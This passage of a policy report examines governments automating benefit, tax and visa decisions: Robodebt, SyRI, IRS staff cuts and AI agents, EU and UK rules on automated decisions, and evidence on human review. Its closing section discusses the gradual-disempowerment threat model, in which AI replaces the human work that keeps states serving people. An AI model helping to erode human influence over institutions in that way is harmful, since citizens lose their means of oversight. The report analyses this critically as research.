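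| Germany, tax | Risk filters for employees' returns | Too few staff | 4; 5 in law | None in court; auditors found a breach of the duty to investigate | Nothing | – |
| Bavaria, state offices | Act of December 2026 | Speed, consistency | 6 in law | None yet | Nothing | – |
| Austria, all offices | Family allowance without an application, 2015 | Less work for offices and applicants | 6 in law | None yet | Nothing | – |
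| Australia, Robodebt | Data matching, with officials investigating | A$1.7 billion in savings | 5 | Legal authority | Government conceded a court case, 2019 | Refunds; no debts from averages alone |
| Australia, disability support | Plan for template budgets, 2021 | Saving staff and time | 6 in the 2026 bill as introduced | None | Public criticism, 2021 | A law with wider powers |
| Netherlands, SyRI | Joint fraud teams, 2003 | Finding fraud with linked data | 2 | Proportionality | Court ruling, 2020 | In part, a data-sharing act |
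| South Africa, relief grant | Electronic claims and automated checks, 2020 | Speed in the pandemic, fraud control | 5 | Reasonableness | High Court ruling, under appeal | Nothing yet |
| UK, visas | Streaming tool, 2015 | Lower costs | 2 | None; the case ended before a hearing | Ministry withdrew it, 2020 | Sorting by other attributes |
| UK, asylum | Trials of two language-model tools, 2024 | Up to an hour saved per case | 1 | None | Nothing | – |
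| Canada, visas | Sorting applications from two countries, 2018 | Growing volumes | 4 | Reasonableness of single refusals | Nothing | – |

Four of the ten projects stopped, and South Africa's checks may have to stop if the state loses its appeal. In three of the four that stopped, the government later adopted something similar or broader. The exception is Robodebt, where the government has not gone back to basing debts on income averages alone.

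Systems on higher rungs were no more likely to be stopped than those on lower ones. The Dutch court rejected a system that only picked people for investigation, while Canada's automatic approvals have run for eight years. Litigants and critics objected to false debts, secret criteria and possible discrimination, problems that can occur on almost any rung.

### Later steps that build on earlier ones

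Official documents from Germany and Canada show one step in automation leading to another. German tax offices ran filters that broke the law, and the 2016 reform gave the filters a legal basis. Canada modelled its 2021 system for spouses on its visa software.

In New Zealand, a 2023 law let the Ministry of Social Development, which pays benefits, automate decisions only about some child support payments, according to the ministry's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*. In 2025 the government proposed that the ministry review certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks. The government planned from the start to automate parts of these reviews, according to a disclosure statement by the Ministry of Social Development (2025).

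On 29 May 2026 parliament gave the ministry a much broader power. *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (1News, 2026) reported that the ministry may now approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under listed provisions, with appropriate safeguards. According to Crimp's *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*, parliament debated the bill under urgency, skipping the committee stage where the public can comment.

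The ministry's notices under the new law still cite section 363A, which parliament added in 2023 for child support. The government therefore widened an existing provision and didn't have to design a new one. Within three years, the ministry's power had expanded from one kind of payment to benefits in general.

These examples show that an earlier step can make the next one cheaper or easier to defend. A ratchet also requires that steps be hard to reverse, which the examples do not show. A bad precedent can also help opponents, as Robodebt did when Australia amended its disability law to require that debts be explained.

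### Staff cuts at the US tax agency

Automation could become hard to reverse if an office automates a task, lets its experienced staff go and then has nobody who can take the task back. At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, the largest staff cuts came before automation and had other causes. In 2025 the administration set out to shrink the whole federal workforce and offered employees paid leave or early retirement if they resigned.

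The *Snapshot Report* (2026) from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, states that 31,273 people left the agency between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of the workforce. New hires reduced the net loss to 28%. The agency lost about a third of its revenue agents, who audit taxpayers, and its IT department shrank by 42% through departures and reassignments.

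Treasury leaders expected AI to help make up for the lost staff, as TIGTA's *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) noted. In the same memorandum, the inspector general warned that the IRS would still need experienced people to interpret new tax laws and change complex code. In November 2025 the agency began introducing AI agents from the software company Salesforce in its legal office, its appeals office and the service that helps taxpayers in difficulty, according to KTVU's *IRS to roll out Salesforce AI agents following workforce reduction*. The last two deal with people who dispute the agency's decisions, so it matters whether the agents only find documents or also suggest outcomes.

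But the growth of AI at the IRS began well before the cuts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. Part of the increase came from better record-keeping, since 43 uses had started before August 2022 but were listed only later. Even so, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that most of the 126 began between mid-2022 and mid-2025, when the IRS had extra money from Congress.

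The cuts also held automation back. One team that tested new AI tools lost half its staff, and the agency paused or suspended support for 10 of the team's 11 projects. An official told GAO that the IRS might never use a model that ranks tax returns for audit, because it might have too few auditors to act on the results. Fewer audits also produce less data for training later models. The team overseeing AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

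An agency that loses experts quickly may therefore become worse at both running automated systems and managing without them. The second effect matters more for a ratchet, and the IRS figures give some direct evidence of it. The IRS invited back 1,262 people who had accepted deferred resignation, but only 422 had returned by January 2026. It also moved 1,173 employees from other units, against their will, to help with the filing season. More than half of them held senior or specialist grades, but the work was mostly answering taxpayers' questions, a job graded much lower.

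These figures support the assumption in the earlier numerical example that going back costs extra. They probably overstate how hard it is to go back, because people on paid leave had little reason to return early. The agency found more than 2,200 people for its taxpayer service unit within a few months, although about a quarter already worked there. Telephone staff are easier to replace than people who understand a tax system written in a 60-year-old programming language.

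### How the tax agency performed afterwards

GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) explains that the IRS made the employees who processed returns and answered taxpayers stay until the 2025 filing season was over, so that season is weak evidence of the cuts' effects. The 2026 season was the first real test of those effects. In December 2025, an internal report predicted that critical systems would not be ready in time and that staff would be too few or poorly trained.

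The season went better than that. FedScoop's *IRS inventories rose in 2026 following staff cuts, programming delay* reports that the inspector general's interim findings showed a largely smooth season and progress in automating amended returns. But unprocessed items rose from 1.9 million to 2.4 million by the end of February, and more than 72% of amended returns were overdue. Managers blamed part of the rise on software for paper returns that was not finished until mid-February. The losses in IT may have contributed to that delay.

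The effect on enforcement looks more serious. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reported that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 financial year. Other factors can also affect audit revenue, so the cuts may not account for the whole fall.

However, the cuts only returned the IRS workforce to its October 2021 size, according to TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service's Readiness for the 2026 Filing Season* (2026). *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the inspector general again called the headcount "consistent with historical staffing" but said that many experienced employees had left. Headcount is a poor guide to whether an office could take a task back from software, because a new recruit and a specialist with twenty years' experience count the same.

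### Shorter waits at the Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US pensions and disability benefits, also cut its staff in 2025. The number of employees available for its national telephone line fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month that year, up from about 300,000 the year before. The agency served 65% more callers in total, according to its inspector general's report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

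The average wait fell to 7 minutes by September 2025. Automation accounts for part of this drop, because it answered common questions and freed staff for other calls. But the new telephone system had been in place since August 2024, before the cuts, and the largest improvement late in the year began in July 2025, when the agency started assigning about 1,000 employees from local offices to the phones each day. The wait fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. The inspector general did not examine how this affected people visiting those offices.

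The official figure also counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. In September, callbacks came after about 62 minutes on average, while callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes. If callers chose callbacks that month as often as they did over the whole year, the average time before speaking to someone was about 50 minutes. People can do other things while they wait for a callback, so this wait is less of a burden than 50 minutes on hold. Another 25 million calls over the year ended without service.

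The agency reported further improvements in 2026. GovCIO's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* quotes the agency's commissioner as saying that the backlog of first disability claims fell from nearly 1.3 million in 2024 to 853,000. If that figure is right, many disabled people are getting a decision sooner. The agency could still move staff to where the automated service was not enough, which is evidence against a ratchet so far.

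### The New Zealand union's claims

In August 2026 the Public Service Association, New Zealand's largest trade union, warned in *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) that job cuts had left the Ministry of Social Development unable to do its work properly or to monitor its growing use of automated decisions. The warning followed news that the ministry had wrongly suspended some people's benefits.

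The statute and official notices support the claim that automation is growing. Two notices in the New Zealand Gazette show that the ministry has used automation since 1 July 2026 to review two benefits for people who care for other people's children. The May notice, *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026), announced an updated standard for automated decisions. The later notice said the reviews were automated to reduce the burden on staff and to "maximise efficiencies".

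The claim that automation will cause more mistakes is a prediction, and the errors of 2026 are weak support for it. According to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some* (2026), the ministry confirmed that it had wrongly suspended payments because staff could not keep up with paperwork from the new yearly reviews. The union itself described this as a law change "processed by real people". Earlier, thousands of pensioners and veterans missed a winter heating payment because nobody had put it on a list of payments exempt from suspension. More staff might have noticed this gap in the law sooner but would not have fixed it.

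The union said the ministry had lost hundreds of employees but gave no exact number and no evidence that automation had replaced them. It has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but its argument about monitoring is reasonable, because staff who cannot clear their own paperwork are unlikely to have much time to check a computer's decisions.

The union also expected the ministry to use more AI, while the ministry told reporters that the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT. Both may prove right, because the broad power covers any "automated electronic system". Like Canada's rule against automatic refusals, the ministry's assurance is a policy it could change.

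### Dependence on suppliers

In June 2025, about 80% of the AI uses at the IRS involved some contracting with outside companies. The agency's procurement office then lost more than 40% of its staff in about a month, including people who knew the technical details of existing contracts. The Treasury also told agencies to prefer commercial products to custom-built ones, partly because its chief information officer considers them cheaper.

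Contracts can affect how many officials an agency employs. The IRS's contract for scanning paper returns ended in May 2025, and a temporary one replaced it. FedScoop reported that officials then could not work out how many people they needed to process returns, because they did not know how much scanning a supplier would do.

This is evidence that agencies depend on suppliers, but not that they are unable to leave them. The IRS cancelled the contract for one of its translation tools without consulting the officials responsible for it, and it let two contracts for AI staff lapse. An agency depends more on a supplier that runs a task no official has ever done, as with the bank checks on South African grants. Even there, the state has defended the checks because of fraud and cost, and nothing in the court case suggests that its contracts with the banks are an obstacle to ending them. Supplier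 dependence could therefore plausibly cause a ratchet, but these cases do not demonstrate one.

### What a new step is compared with

New Zealand's yearly benefit reviews show how a government can change the baseline against which savings from automation are measured. Before the 2025 law, the ministry could decide when to check whether someone still qualified for a benefit. The law made frequent checks compulsory, and in 2026 the ministry cited the burden of those checks as a reason to automate them. Automation saves a great deal of work compared with doing every compulsory review by hand, but some of that work did not exist before the law.

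The government planned the frequent reviews and the automation together, so it knew about the burden in advance. It could also argue that frequent reviews find people who are receiving too little. But anyone who assesses only the automation will miss the decision to review frequently, which made the automation look necessary.

The choice of baseline also affects claims of success. The US Social Security Administration says its average telephone wait fell by 75%, from 34 minutes in 2024 to 8 minutes. But the wait had already fallen to about 12 minutes by September 2024, before the staff cuts. The improvement since that month is 33%.

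GAO found that more than a quarter of the IRS's AI entries did not say how the agency would benefit, so nobody can later check whether those systems achieved their purpose.

The documents show that agencies choose convenient baselines. The claim that this led them to approve steps they would otherwise have rejected is an inference, because no agency has published what it would have decided with a different baseline.

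### Whether proportionality is the cause

The cases do not show that automation went further in countries whose courts use proportionality tests, which we would expect if the tests drove it forward. Australia, whose courts generally do not apply the test, produced the most harmful system in the table and one of the broadest new powers. The only court that applied a proportionality test to a system in the table was Dutch, and it stopped the system.

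South Africa's High Court reached a similar result by asking whether the rules were reasonable. Canadian judges also apply a reasonableness test, but only to individual refusals. How much of a system a court examines may therefore matter more than which test it applies. The Dutch and South African courts examined the rules for a whole system, and both found faults that an individual applicant could hardly have proved.

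Germany's 2016 reform added economy as a reason for skipping an inquiry, separate from proportionality. The legislature seems to have found proportionality too strict, since it would have had less need for the addition if it had expected the proportionality test to favour automation.

The test may still help automation less visibly, because a ministry's lawyers can use the Huber ruling, or the points the Dutch state won in the SyRI case, when they draft the next law. This is an inference, since drafting advice is usually confidential.

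These comparisons show that automation can spread without a proportionality test. But they involve few countries, which differ in many other ways, so they can't show how much a test adds to that spread where one exists. Most of the steps in the table never reached a court that could apply any test to the system itself, so proportionality can explain little of the spread.

### Budgets, backlogs, elections and technology

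Pressure on public money is the most obvious rival explanation. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of automated systems that public bodies had cancelled, describes how governments turn to technology to cut costs when they have to do more with less. New Zealand's minister said the 2026 law would deliver support "without undue drain on resources", and the law carried out a change from the 2025 budget, according to the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026).

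The IRS complicates the explanation that budget pressure drives automation. Its AI projects multiplied while Congress was giving it more money, and its leaders wanted still more of them after the money and staff had gone. Extra funds pay for developing automated systems, which agencies then have a reason to use when their budgets are cut. Budget pressure can explain why a ministry automates when it does, but the ministry might still have automated with a larger budget.

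Backlogs were one reason for automating decisions in Germany, Britain and Canada. They are hard to treat as an independent cause, because governments partly create them. However, a sudden increase in applications can overwhelm even an office that the government has not neglected.

Elections had less effect on automation than on the staff who work alongside it. The Trump administration changed the IRS drastically but decided that its predecessor's plan to end paper processing fitted its own priorities. Opposition parties often object to automation, as in Austria and Bavaria, but their position can differ when they govern. Austria's Social Democrats voted for automated decisions while in government, whereas their Bavarian counterparts attacked such decisions while in opposition.

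Technology does not determine how far a government automates its decisions. Canada had the means to automate refusals but left them to officers, whereas Australia used simple arithmetic to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people. New technology did matter in other cases. IRS officials attributed much of the growth in AI to better technology that federal agencies could more easily obtain, and Britain's asylum tools also depended on new technology.

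All four causes explain why governments take new steps. A ratchet has to explain the narrower question of why a system stays in use after its own government or a court has found it faulty. The clearest examples are Australia's software for classifying jobseekers and South Africa's grant checks. Cost was a large part of the reason in both cases, which fits the idea that systems are expensive to reverse better than the idea that each step makes people more willing to accept the next.

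### Cancelled systems and quiet ones

Most of the cases in the table became well known because somebody sued, complained or wrote a critical report, so they are a biased sample. A pilot that an office drops after three months rarely leads to a judgment or an inquiry. A system that works well for twenty years also attracts little attention, apart from occasional research such as the studies of Dutch child benefit and Danish farm subsidies.

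The bias can distort the result in both directions. If the cases leave out abandoned pilots, automation looks harder to reverse than it is. Leaving out stable systems makes automation look more harmful than it is, but also hides how rarely governments go back to human decisions once a system works.

Redden and colleagues correct part of this by surveying reversals. They found 61 cancelled projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, as Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) reports. That is too many for a strict ratchet, in which no step is ever undone. But the survey started from cancelled systems, so it cannot give a cancellation rate. The rate would be about 30% if the same governments had run 200 comparable projects, and about 1% if they had run 5,000.

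Cancelling a system can also change less than it seems to. Britain's streaming tool would count as cancelled, although officers continued to receive applications sorted by software. To measure a ratchet, researchers would have to record whether people, a repaired version or a different system took over the work.

The IRS list comes closer to a complete record because it includes systems before anyone knows how they will turn out. In June 2025 it showed 126 AI uses as active, 14 as paused and nine as permanently retired, so reversals do happen without a lawsuit or scandal. But many uses appeared on the list late, and the agency removed some entries that turned out not to involve AI. The list also mixes audit models with meeting summaries and staff chatbots, which are much easier to switch off than a system that decides what people owe. The public cannot see all of it, because 65 of the 126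 active uses were sensitive or research projects exempt from publication.

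## Legal limits on automated decisions, and whether they hold

In most of the cases so far, either a court or ministry weighed one system's benefits against its harms, or nobody did. A legislature can instead set a fixed limit in advance. It can forbid a kind of automation, as Germany's federal act does for discretionary decisions, or allow it only if a person reviews the result.

A fixed limit applies no matter how well or badly the current system performs. If only a person may refuse a disability benefit, an office cannot use a longer queue to justify automating refusals. But the limit will also block some systems that would do more good than harm, so ministries and companies always have a good reason to ask legislators to relax it.

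### A ban with an exception for laws

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them, or affects them in a similarly serious way. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down "suitable measures" to protect the person's rights;
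- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not set this minimum for decisions authorised by law. The regulation's preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards, but a preamble is not binding on its own.

Public offices mostly rely on Article 22's exception for automated decisions authorised by law, and the state writes those laws. Article 22 therefore mainly requires governments to legislate before they automate decisions. That requirement has some value, as Robodebt showed, but the safeguards in these laws vary. Bavaria's act has no equivalent to Austria's right to object, so Bavarian offices may have to argue that the ordinary right to go to court is a suitable safeguard.

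### When a score counts as a decision

Because the limit applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, an office could try to avoid it by having an official sign the software's result, or by buying a score from another body and calling it advice.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the second possibility in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a probability and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have owed her an explanation. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) notes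 that the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. An organisation therefore has to comply even if nobody complains.

The same reasoning could apply to several of the public systems described earlier. Australia's aged-care algorithm would be an easy case if Australia had such a rule, because the assessor cannot change its result. Britain's Red visa rating would be harder to decide, because officers in Croydon still granted about half of the applications rated Red. The court did not set a percentage for "strongly", so a judge would want to know how often officials depart from a score, and ministries seldom publish that.

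### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes access to essential public services, migration and border control. According to Kastanas and Pavlidis, an office that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, check that its input data are relevant and representative, monitor the results, report serious incidents and, if necessary, suspend the system.

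Article 14 of the act requires that the person overseeing a system understand what it does and where it fails, as well as be able to override or stop it.

The act has gaps that matter for welfare offices. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that a system missing from the list escapes the high-risk duties even if an office's use of it severely affects people's rights. The act's preamble also excludes software that only applies rules written by people. Robodebt's income averaging and most of the Dutch student grant software would probably have fallen outside the act. Article 22 has no such gap, because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

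### How the limits have moved

The high-risk duties for public services were due to apply from August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products to 2 August 2028 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

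That is a fair reason, since an office can hardly prove that it meets a standard that has not been written. According to the regulation, the level of protection stays the same. This is true of most of the duties, but protection is weaker during the sixteen months when offices may install systems without meeting them. The original act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into line. A delay therefore increases the number of systems that get this extra time.

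The same regulation softened a duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller enterprises, but the change also applies to welfare ministries.

Some amendments tightened the rules. The EU banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The amendments also let organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data to look for bias, under strict conditions. That could help an office check whether its software treats some nationalities worse than others.

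Article 22 itself has so far remained in place. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. For contracts, it would no longer have mattered whether a person could have made the decision instead. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the proposal was part of a package that its backers said would save €5 billion by 2029. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that the Commission had not carried out a comprehensive impact assessment beforehand.

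The Council, which represents the member states, first removed the change. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), brought back a milder version. It kept the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions and moved the point about contracts into the preamble. The preamble says that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could make it, and that it should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* solutions. The comparison would then leave out decisions made by a person. The passage concerns contracts, so it would not directly affect benefit decisions, but a ministry's lawyers could use the same argument.

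The May draft would also let an office refuse a request for personal data if it can show that the requester has an "abusive intention", such as deliberately burdening public authorities. Offices that receive large numbers of AI-written requests might be tempted to use this ground. EDRi wanted the law to state that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive in itself.

On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the package would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, so the original Article 22 still applies.

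Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now use computers alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions remain, in substance, only for decisions based on sensitive data such as health records. Ministers may define by regulation what counts as "meaningful human involvement". The government wanted to make automated decisions easier to use, and expected the bill as a whole to add £10 billion to the economy over ten years.

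| Rule | Earlier form | Position in December 2026 | Official reason for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Ban with three exceptions | Unchanged, amendment under negotiation | Legal certainty, lower compliance costs |
| AI Act, high-risk public services | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 | Late standards, heavy compliance burden |
| AI Act, staff knowledge | Ensure it | Support it | Burden on smaller enterprises |
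| UK automated decisions | Ban with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, stricter for sensitive data | Growth, wider use of automation |

Britain, like Bavaria, used to ban automated decisions with some exceptions and now permits them under certain conditions. The EU's record is more mixed. Its member states twice declined to adopt the Commission's wording for Article 22, which suggests that an established right is harder to remove than a duty that has not yet taken effect.

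### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

As outright bans give way to safeguards, more depends on the person who reviews the result. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that prescribed such review. He argued that people generally cannot do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that a promise of human review makes a faulty system look safe, so an agency can adopt it more easily and later blame the reviewer.

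Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, gives several reasons why officials might follow a bad recommendation from an automated system. They have case targets to meet, they may know too little about the system to challenge it, and its mathematics makes it seem authoritative. Rejecting its advice may also require an extra step, such as writing a justification.

Two studies from 2025 support parts of this argument. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. In later interviews,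 they said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. That motive may be weaker in a benefit office, although officials with quotas also have to satisfy their employer.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check in a data-labelling task. Requiring some of them to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong made them more likely to accept bad ones. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it. The participants were not officials and nobody's income depended on their answers, but the result fits Smuha's point about additional steps. It also suggests a simple improvement, which is to let officers flag a doubtful result without having to correct it themselves.

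*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports an earlier set of Dutch experiments in which 1,345 civil servants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, although the civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually careful. Officials may defer to advice whatever its source, in which case replacing the software with a senior colleague would not help much.

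These experiments show that the quality of human review depends on workload, effort and incentives. They do not show that review is useless, but lawmakers cannot assume it works just because a person is present. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of review works, and to get public approval of that evidence before adopting a system. The British asylum trials did not meet this standard, because specialists had removed the bad summaries before officers saw them.

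### Before the decision, on request or afterwards

An office can place human review at three points, and review at each point catches different mistakes. Suppose software proposes 100,000 refusals a year and 5,000 of them are wrong.

Consider an office that issues 100,000 refusals, of which 5,000 are wrong. If officials spend ten minutes checking each refusal before it goes out and notice 40% of the errors, they prevent 2,000 wrong refusals. If the office instead waits for complaints, perhaps 10% of the wrongly refused and 4% of the rightly refused will ask for a review. Even if reviewers spend an hour on each case and make no mistakes, they can correct only 500 errors. If the office reviews 2,000 randomly chosen refusals for an hour each, it will find about 100 errors.

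| Review | Cases examined | Hours | Errors corrected directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 100,000 | 16,700 | 2,000 |
| On request | 4,300 | 4,300 | 500 |
| Random sample afterwards | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100 |

Of the three approaches, only sampling gives a reliable error rate, here between about 4% and 6%, even though it looks worst in the last column. It can also reveal when errors share a cause. If one faulty rule produced 3,000 of the errors, about 60 would appear in the sample, and fixing the rule would help everyone it affected.

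Smuha recounts how Idaho used a formula to set budgets for disabled adults. Recording an additional neurological impairment lowered a person's budget by $8,095, and recording a need for help with eating lowered it by $5,715. Any caseworker would have known that this was backwards, but one who saw only the final budget could easily have missed it. The faults came to light when people whose budgets had fallen brought a class action against the state.

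Review on request lets the claimant supply facts that neither the software nor an auditor has, such as why she missed an appointment. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues for accessible challenges, impartial reviewers, and remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result. Australia's welfare department corrected only individual results when it accepted tribunal rulings against single robodebts but kept using the method that produced them.

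Sampling is useful only if someone acts on the results. Britain's asylum summary tool stayed in use despite its failure rate. A law could set a maximum error rate and require the office to stop using any system that exceeds it. The Austrian safeguards described earlier require sampling but set no such limit.

### Rules aimed at the ratchet

Human review can correct a decision without making the system any easier to remove. Four other proposals address the ratchet itself.

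The cheapest option is to compare every new step with the original procedure as well as the current one. In the earlier example of an office that cut its staff after introducing triage, this would have shown a saving of 7 weeks instead of 19. The office has to measure its waiting times, error rates and staffing before it automates, because nobody can reconstruct them properly afterwards. Common practice is to compare with the current procedure. The British Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending, has departments compare options with "business as usual", meaning the arrangements already in place. An old baseline can also mislead, since an office that handled 50,000 claims by hand might not have coped with 100,000. Publishing both comparisons, adjusted for the number of claims, would solve most of this problem.

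Expiry dates mean that the government has to argue for a system again. They require parliamentary time and an evaluation, and suppliers may charge more for a contract that could end early. France tried this in its finance law for 2020, which let the tax and customs authorities collect and analyse public posts on online platforms as a three-year experiment. Parliament later extended and widened the experiment. Good results may justify an extension, but an expiry date has little effect if the office has already dismissed the people who could do the work instead.

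Cumulative impact assessment examines the combined effect of several systems on the same people. Assessments under the AI Act and Canada's directive cover one system at a time, so if three tools each delay a claimant by a week, no assessment may record the full three-week delay. A cumulative assessment would need a complete register of systems and data that different agencies could link, which is expensive and creates a privacy risk. But it is feasible. EU environmental law already requires developers to consider a project's effects together with those of existing and approved projects. In 2018 Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission published a cumulative assessment of tax and welfare changes, though it did not cover the software used to carry them out.

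The last proposal is to pay for staff who can resume the work. In the earlier invented example, the office's system saves £1.0m a year and would cost an additional £2.0m a year to reverse. Suppose a small team that keeps deciding real cases by hand costs £0.25m a year and reduces that additional cost to £0.5m. If the system turns out to cause £2.5m of harm a year, dropping it would leave the office £0.5m a year worse off than if it had never automated, compared with £1.75m if it kept both the system and the team.

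If, as before, there is a 70% chance of £0.2m in harm and a 30% chance of £2.5m, the average gain is about £0.24m a year with the team and £0.11m without it. The team would be worth having at any cost up to about £0.43m a year. This assumes the office discovers the harm quickly. A finance ministry looking at one year's budget would see only the extra salaries.

None of the governments in these cases has set up such a reserve for its own sake. Austria comes closest, because officials there must redo every contested decision. The United States Navy did something similar in 2015, when it resumed teaching navigation by the stars, years after dropping it, partly as a precaution against losing satellite positioning. Besides providing a backup, a benefit office's reserve team could decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the software's answer, which would keep the team in practice and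 measure the error rate.

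## Does this path lead to gradual disempowerment?

If an office's software proves faulty, officials kept in reserve can take over the work. Retaining them may also help keep the state responsive to the public, if Kulveit and colleagues are right that states serve people partly because states need them.

### The argument as it applies to states

The argument consists of six claims:

1. States, economies and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
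2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. They act deliberately, for instance by voting, and the systems also need their work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their profits to influence legislation.
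6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is hard to check because nobody has ever seen a state that could do without people. Kulveit and colleagues rely on history. Rulers have needed taxes, soldiers, officials and a population that mostly obeys the law voluntarily. A state that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police with people, who can refuse an order. By contrast, a "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income, has less need to respond to its citizens.

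Kulveit and colleagues expect administrative efficiency, competition between countries and governments' wish for control to push states towards AI. AI can work without breaks, apply policy more consistently than officials and, in the long run, cost less. It also offers governments more control because it can't be bribed and won't disobey out of conscience. Efficiency and control are hard to separate in practice, because a ministry that replaces caseworkers to save money also loses people who might have objected, as Colleen Taylor did to Robodebt.

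The outcome could be relative disempowerment or, in a more extreme form, absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well while their influence shrinks. Crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to work out which laws to pass and even what the law is. In absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms or struggle to meet their needs, and the state treats human involvement as a source of delay. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because many of the usual signs of good government would be improving.

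The claim that trouble spreads matters particularly for welfare. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes the profits to pay everyone an income. This would solve an economic problem, but people who used to fund the state would now depend on it, which would give the state leverage over them. A wrongly refused benefit would also do more harm than today, because most people would have no wage to fall back on.

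*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises a related idea, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative-risk hypothesis, in which many less severe harms from AI gradually weaken political and economic institutions until they collapse. Her scenario combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. It differs from Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which institutions keep running but stop serving people. The welfare cases include surveillance and violations of rights, but no collapse. The Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, but the country's courts and parliament kept working.

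### How well the cases fit the argument

Benefit claimants and visa applicants offer a partial test of whether states serve only the people they need. People out of work pay little income tax and visa applicants abroad usually can't vote, so the state's need for them gives them hardly any protection. Badly designed systems harmed both groups, but Dutch judges stopped SyRI and a charity's lawsuit ended Britain's streaming tool. However, the judges, lawyers and campaigners were mostly people whose work, taxes and votes the state does need, so these cases can't show what would happen in a state that needed hardly anyone.

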